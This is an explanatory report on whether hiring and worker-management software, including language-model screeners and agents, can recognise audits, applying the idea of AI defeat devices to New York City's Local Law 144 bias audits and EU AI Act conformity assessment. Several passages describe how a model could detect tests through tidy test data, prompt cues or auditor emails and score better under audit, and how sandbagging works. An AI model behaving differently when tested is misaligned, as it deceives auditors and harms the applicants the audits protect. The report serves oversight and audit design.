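# Evaluation awareness in audits of workplace algorithms

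## What it means for a workplace algorithm to recognise an audit

Employers use software to screen job applicants, assign shifts, measure output and occasionally recommend dismissals. Such software can discriminate, so some governments require checks on it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, to show that the systems meet its requirements before they are sold or used. These checks assume that a system behaves much the same under inspection as it does at other times. Research on AI safety gives reason to doubt that assumption for some systems, which may be able to detect when someone is testing them.

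In an invented example, an auditor tests a large employer's résumé screener with 200 synthetic applications with matched qualifications. Half have names common among white Americans and half have names common among Black Americans. The screener recommends 50 of the 100 applications with white-associated names and 49 of the 100 with Black-associated names. Over the following year, it recommends 50% of the real white applicants and 35% of the real Black applicants, although the two groups are equally qualified on average. The auditor's figures were correct for the synthetic applications, but everyone who read them assumed that the screener treated real applicants the same way.

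The screener is an algorithmic manager, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about workers, such as hiring, task allocation, scheduling, evaluation or dismissal. The term refers to the system's role in the work, regardless of its technology. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 workers about workplace AI, similarly uses "manager" for any system whose output becomes the default instruction, including rule-based systems.

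The auditor carried out a snapshot audit, a check made at one time or over one fixed period, whose result people rely on until the next check. Audit-time behaviour is what a system does during an audit, as distinct from what it does in ordinary use. An adaptive manager is an algorithmic manager whose behaviour depends on what it infers about its situation, including whether someone is testing it. Nothing in the example so far shows that the screener is an adaptive manager.

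Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to infer, that someone is testing it. A model can have the ability without the tendency. For example, it may answer correctly when a researcher asks whether a prompt belongs to a test, yet never raise the possibility while sorting job applications. A model could also recognise a test and behave exactly as before. Some audits give the model nothing to recognise, as when an auditor computes selection rates from last year's records without sending the model any input.

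Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. It makes a system look less capable than it is, unlike the screener's behaviour, which made it look better under audit than in use. A tool that monitors staff messages might sandbag on a test of whether it can work out from emails who is pregnant, because the tool is easier to approve if it fails.

### Ferrara's three conditions

The screener behaves like what car regulators have for decades called a defeat device. This is a component that detects an emissions test and changes how the engine runs so that measured emissions are lower than in normal driving. Volkswagen's diesel software is the best-known example. Ferrara (2026) applied the term to AI in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*. The definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so an auditor can apply it without deciding what a model intends or understands.

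Let M be the model, and let φ_stated be the stated criterion for passing the evaluation. Inputs come from different distributions during evaluation and deployment. M contains a defeat device if some measurable property π of the input meets three conditions.

A property π is a **discriminator** if it occurs at different rates in the test and in use, so that P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π). For example, the auditor's applications might share a layout, contain no spelling mistakes, or arrive through an account that no real applicant uses.

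The swap condition holds when the model's outputs differ systematically according to whether the property is present, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model's outputs nor its operators disclose that π works as a switch. The screener meets this condition if it treats the two groups evenly when résumés have the tell-tale layout and unevenly when they don't, and the vendor's documentation doesn't mention the difference. To establish the difference in treatment, someone has to submit the same résumés with and without the layout, holding everything else fixed.

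**Gap:** E_eval[φ_stated(M)] − E_deploy[φ_stated(M)] ≥ Δ, with Δ > 0. On average the model scores higher on the stated criterion under evaluation, by at least some margin Δ. Let the criterion be the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. In the audit the ratio was 49/50, or 0.98. In use it was 35/50, or 0.70. The gap is 0.28. (An impact ratio belongs to a batch of applications and not to any single output, so the averages here have to run over batches.)

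Ferrara separates the stated criterion from the intended one, φ_intended, which is the accurate measurement that the evaluation exists to provide. The screener satisfies the stated criterion but defeats the intended one. The distinction is especially important for sandbagging, where the gap at first seems to run the wrong way because the model scores lower in the test. Ferrara resolves this by reading the stated criterion as "approved for deployment", which a model can meet by scoring low on a dangerous ability. This works, but it means that whether a behaviour counts can depend on how someone words the criterion. The problem hardly arises for bias audits, because a flattering score helps the system pass.

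The definition excludes two kinds of case. The first is declared refusal. If the screener returned the auditor's applications with a notice that they looked like test records and that it would not score them, its behaviour would differ between test and use, but openly, and no favourable gap would mislead anybody. The second is incidental distribution shift, where a model does worse on unfamiliar material. A screener that reads badly scanned résumés less accurately will have worse figures in real use than on an auditor's clean files, but no property of the input triggers a switch in its behaviour.

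The second exclusion is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose the synthetic résumés contain no gaps in employment, the screener marks applicants down for gaps, and real Black applicants have more of them. The absence of gaps is then a measurable property that differs between test and use and affects the screener's output. Nobody has declared it as a switch, and the impact ratio is higher in the audit than in use. Read literally, the formulas class this as a defeat device, though it looks much more like the incidental shift that Ferrara means to exclude. The definition seems to need a further clause, perhaps that π affects the output only because it marks a test. The difference matters in practice because more realistic test data would fix the employment-gap problem, whereas a hidden switch would stay hidden as long as the test data still carried the mark that triggers it.

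### Arranged differences and learned ones

The three conditions don't specify where the difference came from, which a regulator would want to know. A vendor could route requests from the auditor's account to another model. An employer could lower the cut-off score for the month of the audit, then raise it again. Ferrara calls such arrangements engineered. The software in these examples doesn't need to be able to detect an audit, because a person does that and probably leaves behind a routing rule, a change log or an email.

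Ferrara calls a difference emergent if the model acquired it in training and nobody installed it. In weak emergence, the first of two grades, the training conditions an operator chose shape the difference without anyone aiming at it. For example, a vendor might tune its screener on thousands of paired résumés that differ only in the name, and reward equal scores. The model may learn to treat applicants equally, or to do so only when the material looks like a paired-résumé test. Both earn the same reward, and the vendor cannot tell which one the model learned because it measures progress with more paired résumés.

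Strong emergence requires no such targeted conditions. Ferrara proposes pretraining as one possible route. The pretraining text includes a great deal about audits, monitoring and deception, and a model that learns to predict it may incidentally learn a representation of what an evaluation looks like. Ferrara offers natural emergence as a working hypothesis and concedes that critics interpret the main experiments differently. In the leading experiment, the researchers' prompt told the model about its training, which might count as creating targeted conditions.

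Ferrara assembled thirty documented cases, of which nineteen are emergent and eleven engineered. These counts are weak evidence of how common each origin is, because Ferrara picked cases that already met the definition. None of the strongly emergent cases depends on metadata, meaning signals outside the content, such as the account or address a request comes from. If a screener treats an auditor's account differently from everyone else's, the first suspicion should therefore be that a person engineered the difference. The two origins can also mix, as when a vendor discovers a learned difference, likes the audit results and leaves the difference in place.

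### Scoring formulas, language models and agents

A fixed scoring formula cannot infer that it is being audited. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose tools were of this kind, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, a classifier turned features of their play into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". The same features always produce the same score. An operator could still swap in another classifier for the audit or change the 0.5 threshold, and a programmer could add a rule to fixed code that detects tests, which is how the emissions software worked.

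Determinism also helps the auditor. Bommasani and colleagues relied on it to compute how every applicant would have fared at every position. An auditor with the classifier and the employer's records could likewise rerun old applications and look for scores that don't match those in the records.

Scepticism about evaluation awareness is well founded here, because much of the software that manages people is this simple or simpler. In a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, the OECD found that 90% of firms in the United States had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey covered fifteen uses, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor performance, but did not include hiring. The OECD describes the tools as "not necessarily AI-powered".

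The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate decisions. The adoption figures it cites are uncertain. One 2024 survey found that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers, while another found that 14.5% of firms use it. None of these surveys sorts tools by whether they could detect signs of a test, so the claim that most could not is a reasonable inference from how people describe the tools. But the pymetrics records end a month after ChatGPT appeared, so we cannot tell from them what employers have bought since.

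A language model can respond to cues in its prompt, and a hiring prompt has plenty of room for them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) describe how such a résumé screener works in *Can AI Judge You?*. The employer supplies job requirements, screening rules and permissions, and the applicant supplies a résumé. The requirements, rules and résumé can all reach the model as ordinary language, and the model returns a judgment in the form the employer requested. An auditor's phrasing therefore reaches the model through the same channel as the evidence, whereas a games classifier would receive only a row of numbers. Ferrara lists the structure of the prompt, hints about who is asking and signs of monitoring among the possible triggers, and a model that reads free text could respond to any of them.

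How much the model can detect depends on what a single prompt contains. Roy and colleagues compare six forms of judgment, including a yes-or-no recommendation, a numerical score, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of a list. If the screener scores one résumé at a time and retains nothing between requests, it cannot detect that two applications are identical except for the name. If it ranks a list that includes both, it can compare them. Researchers therefore distinguish transparent tests, whose material makes their purpose plain, from disguised tests, which are built so that no single prompt reveals it. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for bias in how models allocate money, includes both. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), models described 89% of transparent bundles of material as fairness or bias tests, compared with 2% of disguised ones.

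Roy and colleagues also argue that readiness for use belongs to the configured system, including its rules, prompts and permissions, and not just to the underlying model. This complicates audits, because an employer can change how the screener behaves by editing a sentence in the prompt, without changing the model that the auditor examined.

Personnel departments now use language models, though the surveys are vague about what for. Among 1,725 people surveyed for *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 36.3% used AI for human-resources purposes weekly or daily, and 26.2% never did. Drafting a job advertisement would count as such a use, and so would ranking candidates. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a study of German companies, found that over 20% of respondents' departments used no AI tools. Respondents saw the use of older predictive machine learning as limited, while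 language models had recently become more common. This slightly weakens the sceptic's case, since the tools now spreading are the ones that can respond to context.

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, usually with memory and tools such as email. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes a full manager agent, which would have to break a goal into tasks, assign them to human or AI workers, track progress and revise the plan as needed. Such a system could learn when audits happen as well as what they look like. It might find the auditing firm's message in its inbox, or detect a burst of unusually tidy applications every January. Hiding the purpose of each prompt would therefore not be enough to disguise a test.

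Agents that manage workers are still rare enough that individual cases make the news. Andon Labs, a safety startup, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a lease in San Francisco and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at a café the lab also runs screened résumés and made job offers without human involvement.

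In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes a post in which the lab added, "we had to remind her to act". Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it, but the policy was still in storage, and Luna applied it once the lab told it to search. An agent that needs such reminders would probably not keep track of an audit calendar on its own.

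## What New York City's bias audits measure and what they miss

An employer in New York City can comply with Local Law 144 without anyone testing its hiring software. The auditor usually counts decisions the software has already made about real applicants, so evaluation awareness matters little in these audits. But they have other weaknesses, and in some cases the city lets auditors use invented applicants instead.

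The law dates from 2021 and took effect in July 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* contains the definitions and formulas. The rule covers software that produces a score, tag, recommendation or ranking by methods in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. It applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A résumé screener built on a language model can fall under the rule, as can a trained classifier like those pymetrics sold, but a formula whose inputs and weights a manager chose by hand does not.

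### From selection rates to impact ratios

The auditor must be a person or group capable of impartial judgment who has had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. The rule's definition of an independent auditor doesn't mention the audit fee, although the auditor's client is usually the employer or vendor whose tool is being audited. In a public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule, one person warned that auditors would become an industry with commercial interests and might favour large clients.

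For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor starts with the selection rate, which is the number of people in a group who move forward divided by the number who applied. In the rule's own worked example, the tool selected 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

412 ÷ 797 = 0.517

170 ÷ 390 = 0.436

In the example, White applicants have the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, so their rate is the denominator of the impact ratio. For Black applicants, the ratio is 0.436 ÷ 0.517, or 0.84. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that are hidden in the averages for broader groups. Women in the example have a ratio of 0.98 against men, but Black men have a ratio of 0.81 against White men.

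The city's example contains an arithmetic error. The table for race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for an impact ratio of 0.97. The table that splits them by sex lists 395 applicants and 172 selections. Thirteen extra applicants cannot account for 32 extra selections, so at least one table is wrong. With the second table's numbers, the impact ratio would be 0.84. Readers can catch the error only because the tables include the raw counts.

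If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio again divides each group's rate by the highest one. But employers rarely care about the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 25 people with the highest scores, and 20 of them are men, women reach an interview at a quarter of the men's rate. A vendor could also improve a poor audit figure by raising some women's scores from just below the median to just above it, without getting any of them an interview. Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits, warned the city during the rule-making that scores falling into two separate clusters could make the metric misleading.

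Neither the law nor the rule sets a pass mark. The rule's second example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33, and the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. The closest thing to a standard is the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a low published ratio could help someone bring a case. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives employers and developers a strong incentive to aim for 0.8. In Ferrara's terms, 0.8 is an informal stated criterion, which a system or its operator could try to meet without treating applicants fairly.

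A ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. A figure of 0.84 might come from a biased tool, or from a fair tool used on groups of applicants who differ in relevant experience, and the auditor doesn't have to find out which.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and rate. In the city's main example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women. They make up 17 of more than 2,500 applicants, so the auditor could have left that ratio out.

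An employer may not use a tool if more than a year has passed since its last audit, but changing the tool doesn't trigger a new audit. A vendor that replaces the language model inside its screener in March can keep citing an audit from January, whose figures describe the old model. Even a new audit may rely on old data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) compared reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors and found that some seemed to cover the same period as the year before. It also found no version numbers or similar details that would let a reader tell whether a tool had changed substantially between audits.

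### Logged decisions and test data

Under the rule, auditors use historical data by default, meaning data that an employer or employment agency collects while using a tool to assess real candidates. Any other data an auditor uses is test data.

This makes a large difference to an adaptive manager. If the auditor of the invented screener had used historical data, the audit would have shown a ratio of 0.70 instead of 0.98. The screener would never have received synthetic résumés, so whether it could recognise them wouldn't have mattered. To get a good ratio from its records, a system has to select the groups at similar rates in its ordinary work, which is what the audit is supposed to encourage.

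The rule doesn't fix the period that the records must cover, which leaves some room for manipulation. An employer that knew the auditor would take January to March could relax its cut-off score for those months. An agent with access to the correspondence could in principle learn which months count and do the same. Someone could also choose the records afterwards. Gerchick and colleagues describe a risk that researchers call discrimination-hacking, in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering figures. Neither method requires software that can recognise a test or tell a real applicant from an invented one.

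An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the rule doesn't define. The published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how the test data came about. The rule gives three examples:

- An employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on test data or on other employers' records.
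- An employment agency with six months of its own data, too few to be statistically significant, may use test data again. It may also rely on other users' records if it contributes its own.
- An employer with three years of sufficient data may not use test data at all.

The exception therefore applies mainly to new tools and to employers that process few applicants. In these audits, the auditor has to obtain or invent applicants, so a model might recognise that it is being tested. The rule requires a description of the test data but doesn't require the data to resemble the employer's real applicants.

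Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the reports, 75% (about 33) used historical data, 16% (about seven) used test data, and 9% (about four) didn't make clear which they used. So at most eleven reports could have involved a test for a model to recognise.

The true number is smaller, because some of the test data had little to do with the tools. In at least one case, the auditor generated fake scores with `random.uniform`, a Python function that returns random numbers. An audit of such scores doesn't measure the tool's behaviour at all. If the generator treats every group alike, about half of each large group will score above the median and the impact ratios will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. One report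 that relied entirely on test data came with a colour-coded dashboard that showed every result for the tool in green.

The immediate problem with test data in this sample was that it could be meaningless, whether or not a model could detect it. Detection could become more important as more employers buy screeners built on language models. A new screener has no records of its own, so a conscientious auditor will run it on realistic test applications. The more realistic those applications are, the more it matters whether the model can tell that they are tests.

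### How records can give a false picture

An audit of real decisions can still leave serious discrimination unmeasured. Audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues found that almost no audit went beyond the required categories. Suppose a screener assesses 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group is over 50. It selects 60 of the 100 younger men and 20 of the 100 older men, and the same numbers of women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, so the impact ratio for sex is 1.00. Older applicants are selected at a third of the rate of younger applicants, but no figure in the audit shows this.

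A vendor that tunes its screener to equalise the audited ratios could produce such a result without intending to. If there are many equally accurate ways to rank applicants, rewarding the screener for balance on sex and race doesn't constrain how it treats age. The screener would have learned to do well on what the auditor measures, but it wouldn't contain a defeat device, because it would behave identically in the audit and in use.

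Applicants who don't state their race or sex are also missing from the ratios. The auditor reports how many there are and leaves them out of the calculation. The city's example has 250 such people. To see how much they could matter, one can apply a method from Gerchick and colleagues, who assume that everyone with missing information belongs to one group and calculate the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have. If *s* members of the group were selected out of *n* known applicants, and *x* people are unknown, then

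*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

For the Black applicants in the example, *s* is 170, *n* is 390 and *x* is 250. Their selection rate could be anywhere from 26.6% (170 ÷ 640) to 65.6% (420 ÷ 640). If the White rate stays at 51.7%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the published 0.84.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the people with missing demographic data probably don't all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they are divided in the same proportions as the known applicants. About 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.77 and 0.94. That range is much narrower but still includes values below 0.8. Across the published audits with enough information for the calculation, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one.

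In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, far more applicants were unknown than known. Nothing suggests that employers created these gaps on purpose. To exploit them, an employer would have to link the voluntary demographic forms to the applications and treat people who left them blank differently. A screening tool that receives only résumés has no obvious way to detect who filled in the form, so such a difference would more likely be built in deliberately than learned.

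Pooling creates a further difficulty. One audit can combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and each may rely on the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. In this invented example, a large employer and a small one share an audit:

| | White applicants | Selected | Black applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 900 | 450 | 900 | 450 | 1.00 |
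| Employer B | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 470 | 0.94 |

Employer B selects Black applicants at less than half the rate of White applicants, but can post the pooled figure of 0.94 on its website. Pooling can also suggest a disparity where each employer selects both groups at the same rate. Suppose one employer selects half of its applicants, 900 of them White and 100 Black, while another selects a tenth of its applicants, 100 of them White and 900 Black. Each has a ratio of 1.00. Together they select 460 of 1,000 White applicants and 140 of 1,000 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.30.

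Employers that pool their records to audit a fixed classifier share the same scoring, though they may set different cut-offs. When the screener is a language model, the scoring may differ too, because each employer writes its own prompt. A pooled audit of a prompted screener therefore averages over what are in effect several different screeners.

Readers of published audits often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results repeated without explanation, which they call silent duplicates. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers is a plausible explanation, and the rule allows it, but the researchers could not establish the cause in every case.

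Finally, the law covers only hiring and promotion. Software that assigns shifts, allocates tasks, measures output or recommends discipline needs no bias audit, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit that dealt solely with promotion. An agent like Luna, which interviewed applicants and recommended a dismissal, would need an audit in New York for the interviews at most. State laws elsewhere differ in scope but don't require the missing audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois has prohibited AI with discriminatory effects in covered employment decisions since January 2026. Connecticut will require employers to give notice of automated tools from October 2027, but not to audit them for bias.

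### Which employers publish audits

Few employers have published an audit. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants (3%). Gerchick and colleagues counted 13 distinct reports among the 18.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition because a recruiter gives the score no more weight than an interview. Two employers could therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether the employer needed one, a situation for which Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance".

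Some employers may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the full set. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may help explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. An employer that expects a bad ratio can also reclassify its tool, pool its records or stop using the software. Like withholding an audit, these are easier than building software to detect an auditor. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether.

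In Wright and colleagues' collection, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, while in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios. The city's main example has 23, of which one is below 0.8, so it counts among the audits with a low ratio even though 96% of its ratios are above 0.8. In the larger collection, low ratios appeared only in breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

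Auditors didn't always apply the formulas as written. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate can't give a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one such ratio, usually because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. Some reports listed selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. Two of the tools selected applicants who showed signs of cheating, so a high selection rate was bad for a group rather than good.

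Groves and colleagues conducted 16 interviews on how the law works in practice. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors had trouble obtaining the data they thought they needed and worried that vague requirements would let bad actors cherry-pick. The law gives auditors no right of access to the tool. An audit based on records doesn't require that access, but it does depend on the employer or vendor handing over complete records.

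### Enforcement since the Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

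DCWP took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so they were not a random sample. The 17 potential violations therefore came from companies that had made some effort to comply, and the review did not cover companies that had published no audit.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of those calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Rejected applicants would also have little basis for a complaint, since one person's rejection doesn't reveal a selection rate.

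DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, to check whether employers renew their audits each year and to consult the city's technology office. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance.

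Resources have since grown. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Sam Levine, who had been commissioner for ten months. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has also emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Searches for a Local Law 144 case in 2026 found none, though one may exist. The rule itself appears unchanged, as the city's page in July 2026 still listed the version that took effect three years earlier.

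DCWP agreed to use a wider range of investigative methods, including demonstrations of the tools. An inspector at a demonstration could find things that no table of ratios contains, such as a rule in the prompt that penalises gaps in employment. But demonstrations could also make evaluation awareness a concern again, because the employer or vendor knows the test is happening and the model may be able to infer it from the material. An inspector could guard against this by comparing the tool's decisions in the demonstration with its logged decisions on similar applicants.

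## What EU conformity assessment tests, and when

New York's auditors mostly count decisions a tool has already made. The EU AI Act instead requires a check, called a conformity assessment, before a tool makes any. There are usually no real decisions to examine at that stage, so the evidence has to come from tests, which a model may be able to recognise.

The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. In hiring, the provider is typically a software vendor and the deployer is an employer, though an employer that builds its own screening system is both.

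### Which workplace systems the Act covers, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that point 4 of the list covers both hiring and the management of workers. The hiring uses are targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The management uses are making decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. If Luna ran a shop in the EU, its hiring and its management of staff would each make it high-risk. Software that assigns shifts purely by availability might not be high-risk, because it doesn't draw on behaviour or traits.

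A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so a screener that scores individual applicants would probably count.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk under the draft even if a human makes the final decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the exemptions also don't cover parts of a larger system, including an agentic one, if their combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A vendor therefore couldn't exempt a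 hiring agent by splitting it into small procedural tools.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment.

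Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by the new date will face the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that starts selling a screener to private employers in November 2027 and makes no substantial changes afterwards may never have to assess it. No vendor has yet had to complete an assessment under these rules, so no one can yet study how well the rules work.

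### The provider's own check

Providers of employment systems assess themselves, under a procedure called internal control. Annex VI sets out three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the system's technical documentation and judges whether the system complies.
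3. It verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. None of these steps requires anyone to run the system, so a model has nothing to recognise during the assessment itself. But the documentation contains earlier test results. If the model behaved unusually well in those tests, the provider will unknowingly use flattering results in the assessment.

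Some biometric systems, such as software that infers emotions from faces, go through a stricter procedure. If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, the provider must bring in a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. The notified body can demand further tests or run its own. If other means fail, it can obtain the trained model, including its parameters. It also carries out periodic audits and may retest the system during them. An outside assessor with its own test material would have a better chance of catching a model that had learned to respond to the provider's tests.

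Employment systems stay under internal control even when no standards exist. The Commission can extend all or part of the stricter procedure to them, but the Act requires it to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Tests before sale

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical documentation must describe the test data and the metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory effects, and contain signed and dated test reports. The Act sets no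 pass mark, so the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold.

A model is most likely to encounter recognisable test material here, and a strict threshold offers little protection. Suppose the provider of the invented screener requires 95% confidence that the impact ratio is above 0.8. For two groups of *n* applications with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

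√[(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (*n* × *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n* × *p*₂)]

With the original 100 test applications in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.98 runs from 0.74 to 1.30, so the screener fails. With 2,000 applications in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from 0.92 to 1.04, and the screener passes easily. But the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the screener treats test applications. No number of test applications would reveal that its ratio for real applicants was 0.70, far below the interval.

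More realistic test data would make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting in which employers will use the system. The data must also be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. "Errors" presumably means faults such as wrong labels. A provider that tidied up the résumés to meet this requirement would give the model a clue that it was being tested, because real applicants make spelling mistakes and leave things out.

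The rules on sensitive data also favour synthetic applications. To check a screener for racial bias on real people, a provider needs to know their ethnicity, and EU law restricts the processing of that data. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which the Omnibus extended from providers of high-risk systems to deployers and others. The exception applies only when such processing is strictly necessary, and Orrick notes that a company must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data. A provider could argue that synthetic applications are inadequate because its model recognises them, but only if it already suspects this. The restriction doesn't cover sex or age, so a provider could more easily check for those biases on real applicants.

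### Trials on real applicants

Article 60 allows, but does not require, a provider to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions, alone or with employers, before putting it on the market. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. A trial may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

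Participants in a real-world trial must give informed consent after being told its nature and objectives, and they can withdraw at any time. The provider doesn't have to tell the model anything. If it feeds consenting applicants' résumés through the employer's usual software, in the usual format, the input may contain no sign of a trial. A real-world trial is therefore the best opportunity before sale to observe the model's ordinary behaviour.

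Some signs of the trial could still reach the model. An applicant might mention the trial in a cover letter, or the software might attach the consent form or the trial's registration number to each file. An agent with access to the employer's email could read the trial plan. Consent also changes who takes part, since applicants who fear unfair treatment by software may be more likely to decline. Good results in the trial might then not hold for all applicants, even if the model behaves the same way outside it.

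The Act doesn't require the provider to run the same applications through both the laboratory test and the trial, or to explain any difference between the results.

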